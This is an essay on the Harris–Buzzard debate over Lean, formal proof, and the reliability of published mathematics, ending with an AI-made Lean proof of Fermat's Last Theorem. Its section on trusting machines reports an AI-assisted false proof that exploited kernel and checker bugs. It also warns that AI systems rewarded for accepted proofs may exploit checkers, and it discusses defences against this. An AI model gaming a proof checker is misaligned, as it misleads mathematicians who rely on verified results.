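# Michael Harris and Kevin Buzzard on Lean and the formalization of mathematics

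## Who are Michael Harris and Kevin Buzzard, and where have they debated?

Michael Harris, of Columbia University, and Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, are number theorists who have disagreed in public since 2019 about the place of computers in mathematical proof. They argue about formalization, which means rewriting a definition, theorem or proof in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. Buzzard thinks that the published literature has gaps and that mathematicians should learn to write proofs that a computer can check. Harris regards a proof as part of a conversation among people, and asks who gains when machines take over parts of it.

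Harris took his doctorate at Harvard in 1977 and taught at Brandeis University and in Paris before joining Columbia. Much of his research belongs to the Langlands programme, a set of conjectures connecting the arithmetic of equations with highly symmetric functions called automorphic forms. He and Richard Taylor proved one of its central statements, the local Langlands conjecture for groups of n-by-n matrices, and they shared the Clay Research Award in 2007, according to the Helix Center's *Michael Harris*.

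Taylor also supervised Buzzard's doctorate. Buzzard (2024), announcing a talk in Cambridge, recalled being Taylor's student in the 1990s, when Andrew Wiles and Taylor proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is greater than 2. Buzzard's research is also close to the Langlands programme. Both men therefore know from their own work the kind of proof they disagree about, which runs to thousands of pages when everything it relies on is counted.

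### Formalization, Lean and the Xena Project

A published proof leaves out most of its steps, because the author trusts the reader to supply them. A formal proof may leave out none. People write formal proofs in a proof assistant, a program that also checks them, and AI systems now do so as well. The one Buzzard promotes is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. Buzzard (2021), in *What is the point of computers?*, used a piece of school algebra to show how much a machine demands. In Lean the claim and its proof can look like this:

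```lean
import Mathlib

example (x y : ℝ) :
    (x + y) * (x + 2*y) * (x + 3*y) = x^3 + 6*x^2*y + 11*x*y^2 + 6*y^3 := by
  ring
```

The brackets after `example` declare that x and y are real numbers. The equation is the statement, and `ring` is the proof. Buzzard estimates that a proof from first principles would take about thirty lines, because it would have to cite a law of arithmetic every time it reordered a sum or moved a bracket. `ring` is a tactic, a small program that finds those steps and puts them together.

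Mathlib, the shared library that the first line loads, supplies the definition of the real numbers, the theorem that they obey the usual laws of addition and multiplication, and the tactic. Volunteers from undergraduates to professors maintain it. A newcomer who wants to prove something about real numbers can build on their work.

Lean's kernel, a small core inside the system, checks the proof that the tactic has assembled and accepts it only if every step follows by the rules of Lean's logic. A badly written tactic, a careless student or an AI system may fail to find a proof, but none of them can get an invalid one past a sound kernel. The kernel cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended. If Mathlib defined the real numbers wrongly, Lean could accept a valid proof about something other than the real numbers.

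The length of a theorem's statement doesn't indicate the length of its proof. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces the Lean statement of the theorem, which is about as short as the example above.

Early in 2019 Buzzard, Patrick Massot of the University of Paris-Sud and Johan Commelin formalized the definition of a perfectoid space, which comes from the work that won Peter Scholze a Fields Medal in 2018. Such a space looks, near each point, like a standard piece. Even the definition was hard work, because Lean accepts it only after someone has proved a theorem showing that the standard pieces are themselves spaces of the right kind. "Serious piece of research, or elaborate PR stunt? Maybe both," Buzzard (2019) wrote of the project in *The future of mathematics?*, the slides for a talk at Microsoft.

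The same slides describe how Buzzard came to Lean. He had grown nervous about the state of the literature, and Imperial had given him its introductory course on proof to teach. In 2017 he heard a conference talk by Thomas Hales, who had formalized his own proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. That year Buzzard started the Xena Project, a blog and a Thursday-evening club where undergraduates put the mathematics they are learning into Lean. Only two students lasted the first autumn. In the summer of 2018 twenty of them worked on formalizing the Imperial curriculum, and by 2019 Mathlib included undergraduate work on quadratic reciprocity and Sylow's theorems, among many other topics.

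Buzzard illustrates the difficulty the students faced by asking whether x² − 3x + 2 = 0 implies that x is 1. It doesn't, because x could be 2. Proving this in Lean requires showing that 2² − 3 × 2 + 2 is 0 and that 2 is not 1, and in 2017 Buzzard did not know how to do either. A few weeks later, computer scientists wrote a tactic that proved both. By 2019 he was telling his audience that he had begun to mistrust pen-and-paper mathematics.

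Buzzard acknowledges that a formal proof does not always teach anyone something. In 2020 Mario Carneiro used a program to translate a formal proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers, from another system into Lean. The program produced tens of thousands of lines of uncommented code. Buzzard called the result unreadable and granted that a human reader could learn nothing from it except that the theorem was true. Harris thinks such a proof lacks most of what matters about a proof.

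### The encounters since 2019

Harris and Buzzard have exchanged views directly only a few times. They debated in person in Paris in 2019, Harris replied at length to a comment Buzzard left on his blog, and, according to Harris, Buzzard took part in a conversation with Gayatri Spivak in November 2020. Otherwise, they have commented on each other's views separately, Harris more often than Buzzard. In his Microsoft talk, eleven weeks after the Paris debate, Buzzard argued against "proper mathematicians" in general and never named Harris.

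The Paris debate took place on the afternoon of 20 June 2019 at the University of Paris 7-Diderot. PhilMath Intersem (2019), the programme of a yearly seminar on the philosophy of mathematics, lists Harris, Massot and Buzzard under the title "Mechanization of Rigor". The announcement began with points all three could accept: most mathematicians are content with peer review, but some proofs have become too long or complex for experts to check, and some rely on results whose proofs never appeared. The questions for debate were whether machine checking was a turning point and whether there would still be a place for human mathematicians.

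Nobody recorded the session. The surviving account is a message Buzzard posted the next morning in the Lean community's online chat. The thread, archived as *quanta article* (2019) in the Zulip Chat Archive, was about an article on Fermat's Last Theorem that Harris had published in *Quanta Magazine* that month. Buzzard had billed the event in the same thread as a "big bout", with Harris "representing old skool mathematics".

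Buzzard gave what he called "my usual paranoid spiel about how maths was full of holes". A historian in the audience replied that mathematics had always been like that. This was a good reply, since holes alone do not show that anything has gone wrong lately. The discussion then turned to whether one could measure if the problem was getting worse, which proved difficult because the size of a gap changes as people develop new techniques. Massot demonstrated Lean to the philosophers and made a different argument for it. He said that thinking in the way Lean requires makes its users' proofs better, which would be a reason to use it even if the literature were sound.

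Harris, in Buzzard's telling, stood "at the opposite extreme to me". His papers were "just stories/dialogues", and he was not claiming to prove anything.

That one-sentence account comes from the other side of the debate, and Harris seems never to have published his own. The closest thing is his lecture slides from the following year, *Can mathematics be done by machine?* (2020), where he separates his view from two misunderstandings of the word "narrative". The first is that everything is narrative, so mathematics is "only" a collection of stories and more or less any stories would do. The second is that a story has to be about some real thing, and that the real thing is what deserves attention. Harris argues instead that "the mathematics is the narrative", and that a logical argument of the sort a machine can put together deserves to be called mathematics only when it fits into a narrative.

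Harris did not give up on correctness either. In a talk the following January, *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?*, Harris (2021) counted validity among the things one hopes for in a proof, though he called it almost always a routine matter for mathematicians. If he said something similar in Paris, the word "just" in Buzzard's report may be misleading, because a mathematician can hold that his papers are stories and still expect the theorems in them to be true.

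A rougher version of the Paris discussion reached the press in late September 2019, when *Vice* ran a story with a headline about a number theorist who feared that all published mathematics was wrong. In a comment under the Helix Center's *Mechanization of Math* (2019), a reader, evidently Buzzard, objected that the quotation was out of context and that he had been talking about the debate with Harris and Massot.

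That page announced the next occasion, a roundtable on 5 October 2019 at the Helix Center, a forum in New York. Harris sat on the panel with Hales, the historian of science Stephanie Dick, the philosopher Branden Fitelson and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Buzzard was not a participant, but he followed the video stream and commented in the Lean chat, in the thread *Mechanization Roundtable* (2019) in the Zulip Chat Archive. He wrote that only Harris could quote William Burroughs in a discussion about the mechanization of mathematics. A quarter of an hour later he passed on Harris's suggestion that if people told computers what the Langlands programme was, the computers might answer that they were not interested. Buzzard added that he fully intended to tell them.

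The argument behind the joke is that number theorists pursue the Langlands programme because they find it worth pursuing, and a definition typed into Lean does not include that judgement. Jason Rute, another user of the chat, still made the fair complaint that the panel had spent much of its time on AI-based automation, a subject he doubted anyone in the room knew much about.

Harris returned to Burroughs in his 2020 slides, quoting a passage from *Naked Lunch* on the drug dealer who "degrades and simplifies the client". He set it beside the historian Lorraine Daston's account of how offices in the age of calculating machines broke sums into tiny steps to suit the equipment. He expects plans to mechanize mathematical research to lower mathematicians' standing in the same way.

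Those slides are from a course Harris taught at Columbia in the autumn of 2020 with the literary theorist Spivak. Columbia University's listing, *Mathematics and the Humanities* (2020), promised to bring together the ways mathematics and literary criticism "mold the imaginations" of students, and set aside a class near the end for the question of whether machines can write mathematics. Harris's slides for the ninth week offer, tongue in cheek, "Six reasons not to trust humans with mathematics", and Buzzard illustrates two of them. Humans are mortal, so what only an expert knows can die with the expert. They are also imprecise, as in a cartoon where Kevin tells a computer that the polynomial X has degree 1 and the computer replies, like HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, that it's afraid it doesn't see that.

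In November of the same term, in 2020, Spivak told Buzzard, "The digital will never capture the contingent." Harris reported this early in 2022 in *Replies to my fan mail* on Silicon Reckoner. In a January 2021 talk, he had said the sentence came from "the course we taught together last fall". Together, these statements suggest that Buzzard visited the class, though Harris does not say so outright, and he gives no reply from Buzzard. Harris built on Spivak's remark, writing that mathematics as a human activity is "irreducibly contingent" and that philosophers who focus on the part that is easy to formalize miss what drives mathematics.

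By then Buzzard had also commented on Harris's blog, "I think you're being a luddite!" Harris told his audience about the comment in January 2021, stressing that Buzzard was a friend, and later wrote an essay about it, *Luddites are misunderstood*, on Silicon Reckoner. He took the word to mean that Buzzard found him pathetic, and answered that the historical Luddites were workers defending their livelihood and some control over how they earned it.

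Harris started the newsletter Silicon Reckoner in 2021. Its description reads "an opinionated newsletter about the implications of mechanization of mathematics". Harris uses "mechanization" to mean handing mathematical work to machines in general, and he counts formalization as a small part of that. Scholze had used a guest post on Buzzard's blog to challenge Lean users to formalize a theorem of his, and Harris wrote a column for *Quanta* on what the challenge meant. *Quanta* turned it down, and Harris, impatient for an outlet, launched the newsletter sooner than planned. He also wanted to keep himself writing, and to show colleagues in the humanities that mathematics is not as rule-bound as many of them think. When Lean users attacked the newsletter in their chat, Buzzard and Scholze defended him, and Harris thanked both by name.

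Since then the two have mostly written separately. In 2023 Buzzard won a public research grant to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a project he leads at Imperial. In 2024 the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* printed essays by both in a special issue on machines and mathematics. Buzzard surveyed neural networks, theorem provers and large language models, and asked whether computers will one day start reasoning themselves. Harris's essay was titled "Automation compels mathematicians to reflect on our values".

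Harris was still reading Buzzard's blog in July 2026. *This year's NASEM meeting* (2026), on Silicon Reckoner, quotes a post in which Buzzard wrote that any doctoral student not paying $200 a month for the best AI models was crazy. Harris took this as a sign that the industry was pushing even academic holdouts to subscribe. On 4 September, Buzzard announced in *FLT* (2026), a post on Xena, that an internal model at the AI company Anthropic had formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean before his own project could finish.

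## Is the published mathematical literature unreliable?

Buzzard's claim about the literature is milder than the titles of his talks. In *Pure Mathematics in Crisis* (2019), the abstract of a talk in Cambridge, Buzzard asked whether human mathematics was "heading towards a cliff edge". At Microsoft that September, he said there was a small but non-zero chance that "some of our great castles are built on sand". Announcing a talk in Pittsburgh for January 2020, he wrote that the published literature is "mostly correct" and asked whether that was good enough. His main complaint is that an outsider can't tell which parts of the literature to rely on, because only a circle of experts knows.

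### Errors, gaps and missing papers

Buzzard gave most of his evidence in the Pittsburgh talk. As examples of outright errors, he showed two papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the leading journals. Experts currently believe only one of them, and as far as he knew the journal had retracted neither. An important 2015 paper in *Inventiones*, another leading journal, depends on a false lemma. Mathematicians organised study groups on the 2015 paper in 2016, but the short paper exposing the error appeared only in 2019. A 2013 paper in another journal had an inequality the wrong way round. Sébastien Gouëzel found the mistake in 2017 while formalizing the argument in Isabelle, another proof assistant, then worked out a new argument with the original author.

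These papers aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, and Buzzard didn't offer one. They do show that a false step can get past good referees and attentive readers, though in the 2013 case the theorem still held.

Gaps are a different matter, since a missing step may be perfectly sound once someone supplies it. Buzzard found one himself in 1995, the year after Wiles and Taylor repaired the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof used work by Benedict Gross that experts knew to be incomplete. Gross had two versions of what is naturally the same object, with a map φ translating one into the other. Certain operations, called Hecke operators, act on both versions. If T is such an operation on the first and T′ its counterpart on the second, Gross needed

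φ(Tx) = T′φ(x),

which means that operating and then translating gives the same answer as translating and then operating. It is the kind of thing one expects to be true, and Gross assumed it. Taylor told Buzzard not to worry, because he knew another argument that avoided Gross's work completely. Buzzard could get that answer because Taylor was his supervisor.

Sometimes the missing part is a whole paper. Around the start of 2019 Toby Gee, a former student of Buzzard's, and three co-authors released a 285-page paper on abelian surfaces. It extends to these surfaces, in a weaker form, the link with automorphic forms that Wiles had established for curves. Gee and his co-authors cited three unpublished preprints, some online notes, an unpublished German dissertation and a paper whose main theorems had all been retracted. On page 13 they warned that they also needed a formula of James Arthur's.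 Its proof depended on four more papers by Arthur that had not appeared, and on a result that two other mathematicians had announced in 2010 without publishing the proof. Buzzard asked Arthur about the four papers, and none was ready.

Gee and his co-authors were open about the missing pages, but Buzzard had already seen a later paper cite their theorem without mentioning the gap. *Pure maths in crisis?* (Freiberger, 2019) explains that as more people build on an unchecked result, they lose sight of the fact that nobody has checked it. In the chat thread *quanta on langlands* (Commelin, Massot and colleagues, 2020), Buzzard called the missing work "almost certainly fine, and true, and provable -- and also unpublished".

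The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of all finite groups, has a similar problem on a larger scale. Experts announced it in 1983, later realised something was wrong, and by 2004 had written a paper of more than a thousand pages to fix it. By 2018, eight of the twelve volumes meant to set out the whole proof had appeared. One of the project's three leaders had died and the other two were in their seventies. Buzzard told his audience that he believed the experts.

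His example of a proof that depends on secret material comes from 2019, when Jennifer Balakrishnan and four colleagues found every solution in fractions of the equation

y⁴ + 5x⁴ − 6x²y² + 6x³ + 26x²y + 10xy² − 10y³ − 32x² − 40xy + 24y² + 32x − 16y = 0.

Anyone can check that x = 0, y = 2 is a solution, because the remaining terms, 16 − 80 + 96 − 32, sum to 0. Showing that the list of solutions is complete is harder, and for this the proof relies on calculations in Magma, a computer algebra system. Magma's source code is closed and nobody has refereed its algorithms. Someone could move the calculation to Sage, an open system that is also unverified, but Buzzard knew of no plan to do so. "Is this science?" he asked. He objects to more than human error, since he trusts this computer calculation less than a page of undergraduate algebra because a reader can't inspect its steps.

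Referees can miss these errors. As Buzzard understands the job, a referee has to be convinced that the methods in a paper are strong enough to prove its main results. He asks, "But what if the methods are strong enough and the authors aren't?" A referee who works this way can approve a correct theorem with a broken proof, which is roughly what happened with the 2013 inequality.

Buzzard (2025) made the most careful version of his charge in *Where is mathematics going?*, a talk at the Simons Foundation. He said that papers are rarely incorrect, sometimes incomplete and often not refereed carefully, though he put a question mark after "often". He accepted the historians' point that this had been true for at least a century, but asked whether that made it acceptable. He offered a choice between "mostly right" and "definitely right". By his account, the literature is reliable enough for most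 of what mathematicians do with it, but it falls short of the standard they teach first-year students, that every step follows from the ones before.

### Could a stranger rebuild the proof?

Harris's 2020 lecture slides, *Can mathematics be done by machine?*, quote an example about the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles needed to start his own argument. This example best shows how Buzzard's worry differs from a worry about truth.

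To prove Fermat's Last Theorem, Wiles had to show that certain elliptic curves, given by equations such as y² = x³ − x, are modular, meaning that they match highly symmetric functions called modular forms. His method starts with a small part of a curve's arithmetic, the way certain symmetries of numbers permute its points of order 3. The Langlands–Tunnell theorem shows that this part matches a modular form, and Wiles's method can then extend the match to the whole curve. According to Harris, Wiles took the theorem on faith because the experts had checked it, and it is the one step in the proof that Buzzard does not thoroughly understand.

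Buzzard has little doubt that the experts follow the proof, and he has put his confidence in Wiles's proof as a whole at 99.9%. But he asks what would happen if a nuclear war wiped out the experts and someone later dug up and translated the paper literature. The finders might be able to put together a full proof, or they might be unable to because some of the arguments were merely "known to the experts".

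The theorem would still be true after the war, but perhaps no one could prove it. A laboratory can be in the same position when it has a correct result but has lost the notes on how it got there. Evidence that the theorem is true, such as the agreement of people who have studied it, doesn't show whether the written record is complete. Such agreement may even make gaps harder to notice, since living experts can fill them in conversation without writing the answers down.

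The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic released in 2026 changes this example. Buzzard reported on Xena that the proof uses the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. Anthropic lists that theorem among the milestones of the eleven-day run and reports that no unproved placeholders remain. As much of Langlands–Tunnell as Fermat requires therefore now exists with every step written out. Nobody has quite run Buzzard's experiment, because the AI system was trained on modern mathematics, whereas his survivors would have only old journals. But if the Lean files and a description of Lean's logic also survived the war, whoever found the journals would no longer need the experts for this part.

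### Harris's six reasons

Harris put the Langlands–Tunnell quotation under the second of his ironic "Six reasons not to trust humans with mathematics", that humans are mortal. The other five are that they are sentimental, make mistakes, are political, get bored and are imprecise.

Harris illustrates sentimentality with the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. After Google Translate had put it into Chinese and back twice, Jane Austen's line about a single man in want of a wife became "A lucky man must lack a wife." Harris asks whether a human proof contains more than its logical deduction, as Austen's sentence contains more than its literal meaning. If so, a translation into code could preserve the deduction and lose the rest. This argument is about the value of a proof and has no bearing on how many errors the published literature contains.

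Harris writes that deduction should protect mathematics from the unreliability of human perception, but he concedes that this protection is insufficient because "most actual proofs contain mistakes". This is a stronger claim than any of Buzzard's, and Harris can make it calmly because he doesn't think a proof's worth depends on the absence of slips.

His example of politics, the dispute over a series of papers by Shinichi Mochizuki, poses more of a problem for his own side. In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a "serious, unfixable gap" in Mochizuki's proof. One supporter counted between 12 and 18 mathematicians who had studied the proof in depth and believed it. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, had observed that only people in Mochizuki's orbit would vouch for it. Experts discussed the proof at length without settling the matter. To have it checked by machine, Mochizuki's supporters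 would at least have had to write out the disputed step.

Harris quotes Dan Grayson's hope that mechanical checking will relieve referees of tedium. Later in the slides, he gives a less cheerful precedent. Gaspard de Prony, who organised teams of human calculators to produce tables of logarithms, noticed that the workers with the most limited intelligence made the fewest errors. Harris takes the story from Daston, who traces how calculating skill lost its prestige during the nineteenth century as this division of labour spread.

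The last reason, imprecision, is the subject of the cartoon about Kevin and the computer, which Harris heads "Who is right: Kevin or HAL?" The cartoon makes fun of the computer, since any student can see that the polynomial X has degree 1. But HAL has a point, because there is a trivial number system in which 1 equals 0, and over it X is 0 and does not have degree 1. Mathlib's version of the fact includes a condition that excludes this system. Kevin's claim is true of the number systems he has in mind, but he hasn't said which ones those are. The omission is almost always harmless for a working mathematician.

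The ironic list leaves out experts' skill with heuristic arguments, which give good grounds for a conclusion without proving it. If a new preprint seems to contradict a theorem published thirty years ago, an expert may see from such an argument that the two results are compatible, without going through both papers line by line.

In a chat exchange about how mathematicians get by with so few details, Buzzard said that they are "REALLY GOOD" at knowing whether a vague argument can be made formal, and added that the process involves a lot of trust (Buzzard and Hendrix, 2019). His claim about their skill is plausible, because people who understand a subject know roughly what must be true in it and notice when something doesn't fit.

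But this skill doesn't measure how many errors experts miss. In the imagined case, two papers appear to clash, which prompts someone to look. A false lemma that clashes with nothing gives no one that prompt, and the one in *Inventiones* survived a round of study groups. Estimating how well experts do would require formalizing a sample of papers that nobody suspects and counting the errors. Neither success stories nor Buzzard's handful of failures can provide that estimate.

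### Distrust in 2026

Buzzard restated his position in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a July 2026 post on the Xena Project blog. He wrote that nine years earlier he had realised that he "no longer trusted many human mathematicians when it comes to technical details". This is narrower than distrusting mathematics, or even mathematicians' judgement about what is true.

A run of AI-made counterexamples prompted the discussion. In May, ChatGPT disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and several mathematicians who had seen the argument early vouched for it. Buzzard first asked whether anyone had formalized the argument. Nobody had at that point, but a complete Lean version followed on 26 June.

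In July a correspondent sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-written answer to a sixty-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. In a finite group with n elements, combining any element with itself n times gives the identity. Grothendieck had asked whether the same holds for finite group schemes, relatives of groups built from algebraic equations. The document described a group scheme of order 4 for which this fails. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he had a file of 1,076 lines. He took less than five minutes to check that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it expressed the intended claim, and that the proof compiled.

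In the same post he admits that he missed an error in his own area. He had asked two AI systems for an exposition of some theory he needed, and read it through without noticing that one of its claims was false. A company's formalization tool then found the error and produced an explicit counterexample. AI systems can now produce plausible mathematics faster than anyone can referee it, which gives Buzzard's old complaint more force than it had in 2019.

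### Why trust the machine?

In his slides, Harris asks "why are we ready to trust machines more than we trust human beings?" He mentions the usual answers, that machines don't get tired, have no prejudices and don't lie. A better answer is that a reader who accepts a Lean proof relies on Lean's small proof-checking kernel, whose code is public and which applies the same rules to every proof, rather than on the judgement of a few referees about hundreds of pages. Other people can also write their own checkers and run the finished proof through them. Lean Kernel Arena, a site that tests such checkers on valid and invalid proofs, listed more than a dozen in late 2026, in languages from Rust to Haskell.

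Bugs still occur in Lean. In September 2026 Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean 4.33.1 apparently accepting a proof of the theorem a few lines long. The security firm had found a mismatch between the logical definition of a function for extracting part of a text and its compiled version. For a one-byte piece at an astronomically distant position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Together these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, can be proved from that contradiction.

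Trail of Bits stressed that the kernel was not at fault. The proof used `native_decide`, a command that runs compiled code and accepts the result without checking it. Lean records this as an extra axiom, which anyone can see by running `#print axioms flt`. The output lists four axioms: Lean's three standard ones and a fourth with `native_decide` in its name. A reader who looked only for the tick marks on the screen would have missed the extra axiom.

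A bug from that July is more serious, because it was in the kernel. Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance, published an invalid Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, or tripled and increased by 1 when odd. As de Moura explained in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel failed to check part of certain definitions, so an illegitimate expression there could go undetected. The file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker. Nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug let the expression through.

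So a false result got past two separately written programs. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the trick needed two distinct bugs, and that users must keep both programs up to date. His argument holds for accidental errors. Suppose, for illustration, that each checker wrongly accepted one faulty proof in a thousand and their faults were unrelated. Both would then accept about one in a million. That calculation fails if someone designs a proof to exploit both bugs, and Kumar could not rule out that the AI model had seen a report of nanoda's bug. Checkers can also share a bug without anyone intending it. Lean4lean, another checker, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had carried over that part of the original design.

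None of this does much damage to Buzzard's case for the job he had in mind in 2019, which was checking the work of honest mathematicians. Only a program that sent definitions directly to the kernel, bypassing the checks that ordinary Lean code goes through, could reach the kernel bug. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report. Freiberger reported that Buzzard had said in Cambridge, "Computer scientists fix bugs, while we ignore them," and the *Inventiones* lemma is an awkward comparison for mathematicians.

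Proofs written by AI systems need more care, because a system rewarded for getting a proof accepted may find a bug in the checker before it finds a valid proof. In Lean's release notes (2026), the developers advise anyone who has to guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda along with Lean. Before Buzzard ran the 1,076-line file on Grothendieck's question, he looked through it to make sure that it contained only theorems, since Lean code can also delete the contents of a hard drive. This also gave some protection against the July bug, which a file of ordinary theorems could not have exploited. The Lean version of the Erdős counterexample was 1.2 million lines, too long to check this way, and he ran it in a sandbox, which protects the computer but doesn't prevent a false proof from exploiting a bug in the checker.

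## What does a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem add?

Seventeen days before the Paris debate, Harris argued in *Quanta Magazine* that number theorists did not need a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*Why the Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem Doesn't Need to Be Enhanced*, 2019). In 2017 he had heard two logicians, one a set theorist and the other a computer scientist, suggest ways to enhance Wiles's proof. Both told him that number theorists' lack of interest had surprised some of their colleagues. Harris granted that the suggestions made sense as logic, but thought they came from a misunderstanding of Wiles's proof and of the goals of number theory.

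### One proof in ten versions

Harris begins by outlining the proof. Suppose that positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfied aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some odd prime p.

1. Gerhard Frey pointed out in 1985 that these numbers would give an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), with properties that nobody believed possible.
2. The curve gives a Galois representation, which records how certain symmetries of numbers permute points on the curve.
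3. The representation matches a modular form.
4. By a theorem of Ken Ribet's, there would then have to be another modular form, of a type called weight 2 and level 2.
5. No such form exists, so a, b and c don't exist either.

Wiles spent seven years on step 3. In the autumn of 2016, ten mathematicians met in Princeton and proved a similar connection between elliptic curves and modular forms in a new setting. Harris supposes that, if asked to write out Wiles's proof as a sequence of deductions, they would have produced ten different versions, and each would have been right to call their own version Wiles's proof. He concludes that Wiles's proof is not a single text. A computer can only certify a particular text, so a computer check would leave out what number theorists value, which he describes as an "open-ended dialogue" that began with Wiles's paper.

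Nobody asked the ten mathematicians the question, but Harris's guess about them is plausible because they had learned the proof in different ways, some of them long after it appeared.

It also seems right that a proof with many versions isn't identical to any one of them. But the same is true of an algorithm, which many programs can carry out, and programmers still test their programs. A certificate for one version of Wiles's proof would establish the theorem for everybody, though it wouldn't cover steps that appear only in other versions.

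The argument is weakest in its conclusion about value. Harris quotes Michael Atiyah, who called proof "an ultimate check" but not "the primary thing", yet something secondary can still be worth having. Harris does have good evidence of number theorists' priorities. Within months of seeing Wiles's paper, many of the leading ones were trying to supersede it, and a few years later four of them proved the full modularity conjecture, of which Wiles had needed only a part.

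Lean users discussed the article in their chat the same day. Johan Commelin, who had worked with Buzzard on perfectoid spaces, asked Harris, "can't we have both?", meaning a certified text and a starting point for dialogue. Nothing in Harris's argument rules this out, and he did not answer in the thread. Commelin's question leaves open whether the certified text would be worth the years of work that everyone then expected it to take.

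In the Zulip Chat Archive, Buzzard reports that he asked many number theorists, including Taylor, whether a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would interest them, and they were "all completely indifferent". He also asked lots of them, including Wiles, whether they understood all of the existing proof, and they all said no.

Buzzard gave no numbers, but Harris would have predicted the indifference. The other answer is more awkward for Harris. If nobody Buzzard asked understood the whole proof, each of them relied on other people for some of it. A mathematician can regard that reliance as a normal part of a conversation, or as a reason to want a check that doesn't depend on anyone's word.

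### The Central Dogma of Mathematical Formalism

Harris later named the view he was arguing against the Central Dogma of Mathematical Formalism, after Francis Crick's Central Dogma of molecular biology. In his essay on Silicon Reckoner, he takes his statement of the view from Jeremy Avigad, a logician and philosopher. Avigad wrote in 2020 that an informal claim is a theorem if and only if there is a formal derivation of its formal counterpart. A formal derivation is a list of statements, ending with the theorem, in which each statement is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. For Avigad, judging a proof correct is "tantamount to a judgment as to the existence of a formal derivation".

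The "if" half is the claim that a formal derivation is enough. Harris quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote that anyone who has formalized a proof in a language such as Lean has "definitely got a proof", and comments that this "hardly seems controversial". But Harris dislikes the picture of a proof as an object that someone can get, and prefers to think of it as a social process. Euclid would not have known what to do with a Lean file, and Harris suspects that in twenty years one may be no more legible than a Betamax videocassette.

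The "only if" half is that an informal proof is correct only if a formal derivation corresponds to it. Avigad requires only that the derivation exist, not that mathematicians write it or even think about it. Harris does not offer a counterexample, which would be a proof that experts rightly accept but that has no corresponding derivation. He objects that Avigad has not shown that when mathematicians judge a proof, they are judging whether such a derivation exists. In a later note, he apologized for misrepresenting Avigad's intentions and limited his objection to the case where Avigad was describing mathematical practice rather than giving a philosopher's idealized reconstruction of it.

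The Lean proof of 2026 fits Avigad's thesis, because experts accepted Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s and a formal derivation turned out to exist. But it doesn't settle the dispute, since Harris can accept that the derivation exists and still deny that the experts were making a judgement about it.

Harris suggests instead that "the goal of mathematics is to convert rigorous proofs to heuristics", though he calls this an inclination rather than a point of view. Heuristics help mathematicians find new rigorous proofs, which lead to further heuristics. One such heuristic reassured Harris when a preprint seemed to contradict an old theorem of his.

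The history of Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates the cycle. By 1985 most number theorists were convinced of step 3, although nobody knew how to prove it. They learned from Wiles's proof that a match with a modular form can be extended from a small part of a curve's arithmetic to the whole, and they have used his methods on other problems ever since.

A formal proof that nobody can read contributes little to such a cycle. But checking matters even on Harris's account, because he calls rigorous proofs "a necessary input" for new heuristics, and a faulty proof can teach people a false heuristic.

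### Buzzard's project

Buzzard designed his own formalization for people to read. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, gave him £1 million for five years from October 2024. According to the project's public page, Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, Richard Taylor planned almost the entire route of the proof.

For the grant, Buzzard promised to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to the mathematics of the 1980s, not to complete the proof. He would prove in Lean that the theorem follows from results known by the end of that decade, and assume those results for the time being. He also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to create what he calls a dynamic document, in which people could explore the modern proof. According to Lean's page on the project, the work will give researchers formal definitions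 they can reuse and students a reference work.

Buzzard's route follows ideas that Taylor, Chandrashekhar Khare and others developed after Wiles. In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Anthropic's account of its 2026 proof, the company's AI system Claude compares the two projects and says that Buzzard's route avoids both the Langlands–Tunnell theorem and Ribet's theorem, which is step 4 of Harris's outline. If a proof without Ribet's theorem still counts as Wiles's proof, Harris's outline isn't what his ten versions have in common. If it doesn't count, Harris needs some other way to tell a new version from a new proof.

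### Eleven days in August 2026

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds tools for formalization, wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on the theorem. The first attempts failed. Many copies of Claude, called agents, worked in parallel and had some early success, but they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively.

Anthropic credits the later success to Prove2Me, a platform Peng's group had developed. Prove2Me keeps every theorem statement in a graph, linked to the statements its proof relies on. An agent can prove a theorem by assuming those statements are true, while other agents work on them. Each statement also has a plain-language description so that agents can find and reuse it.

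The successful run lasted from 7 to 17 August. Dozens of agents proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses about 29,500. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as long as Mathlib. People occasionally commented on priorities, but they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. The agents did build on earlier human work, adapting 106 files from Buzzard's project and from an earlier formalization of part of the theorem. The opening of the argument also follows Buzzard's plan.

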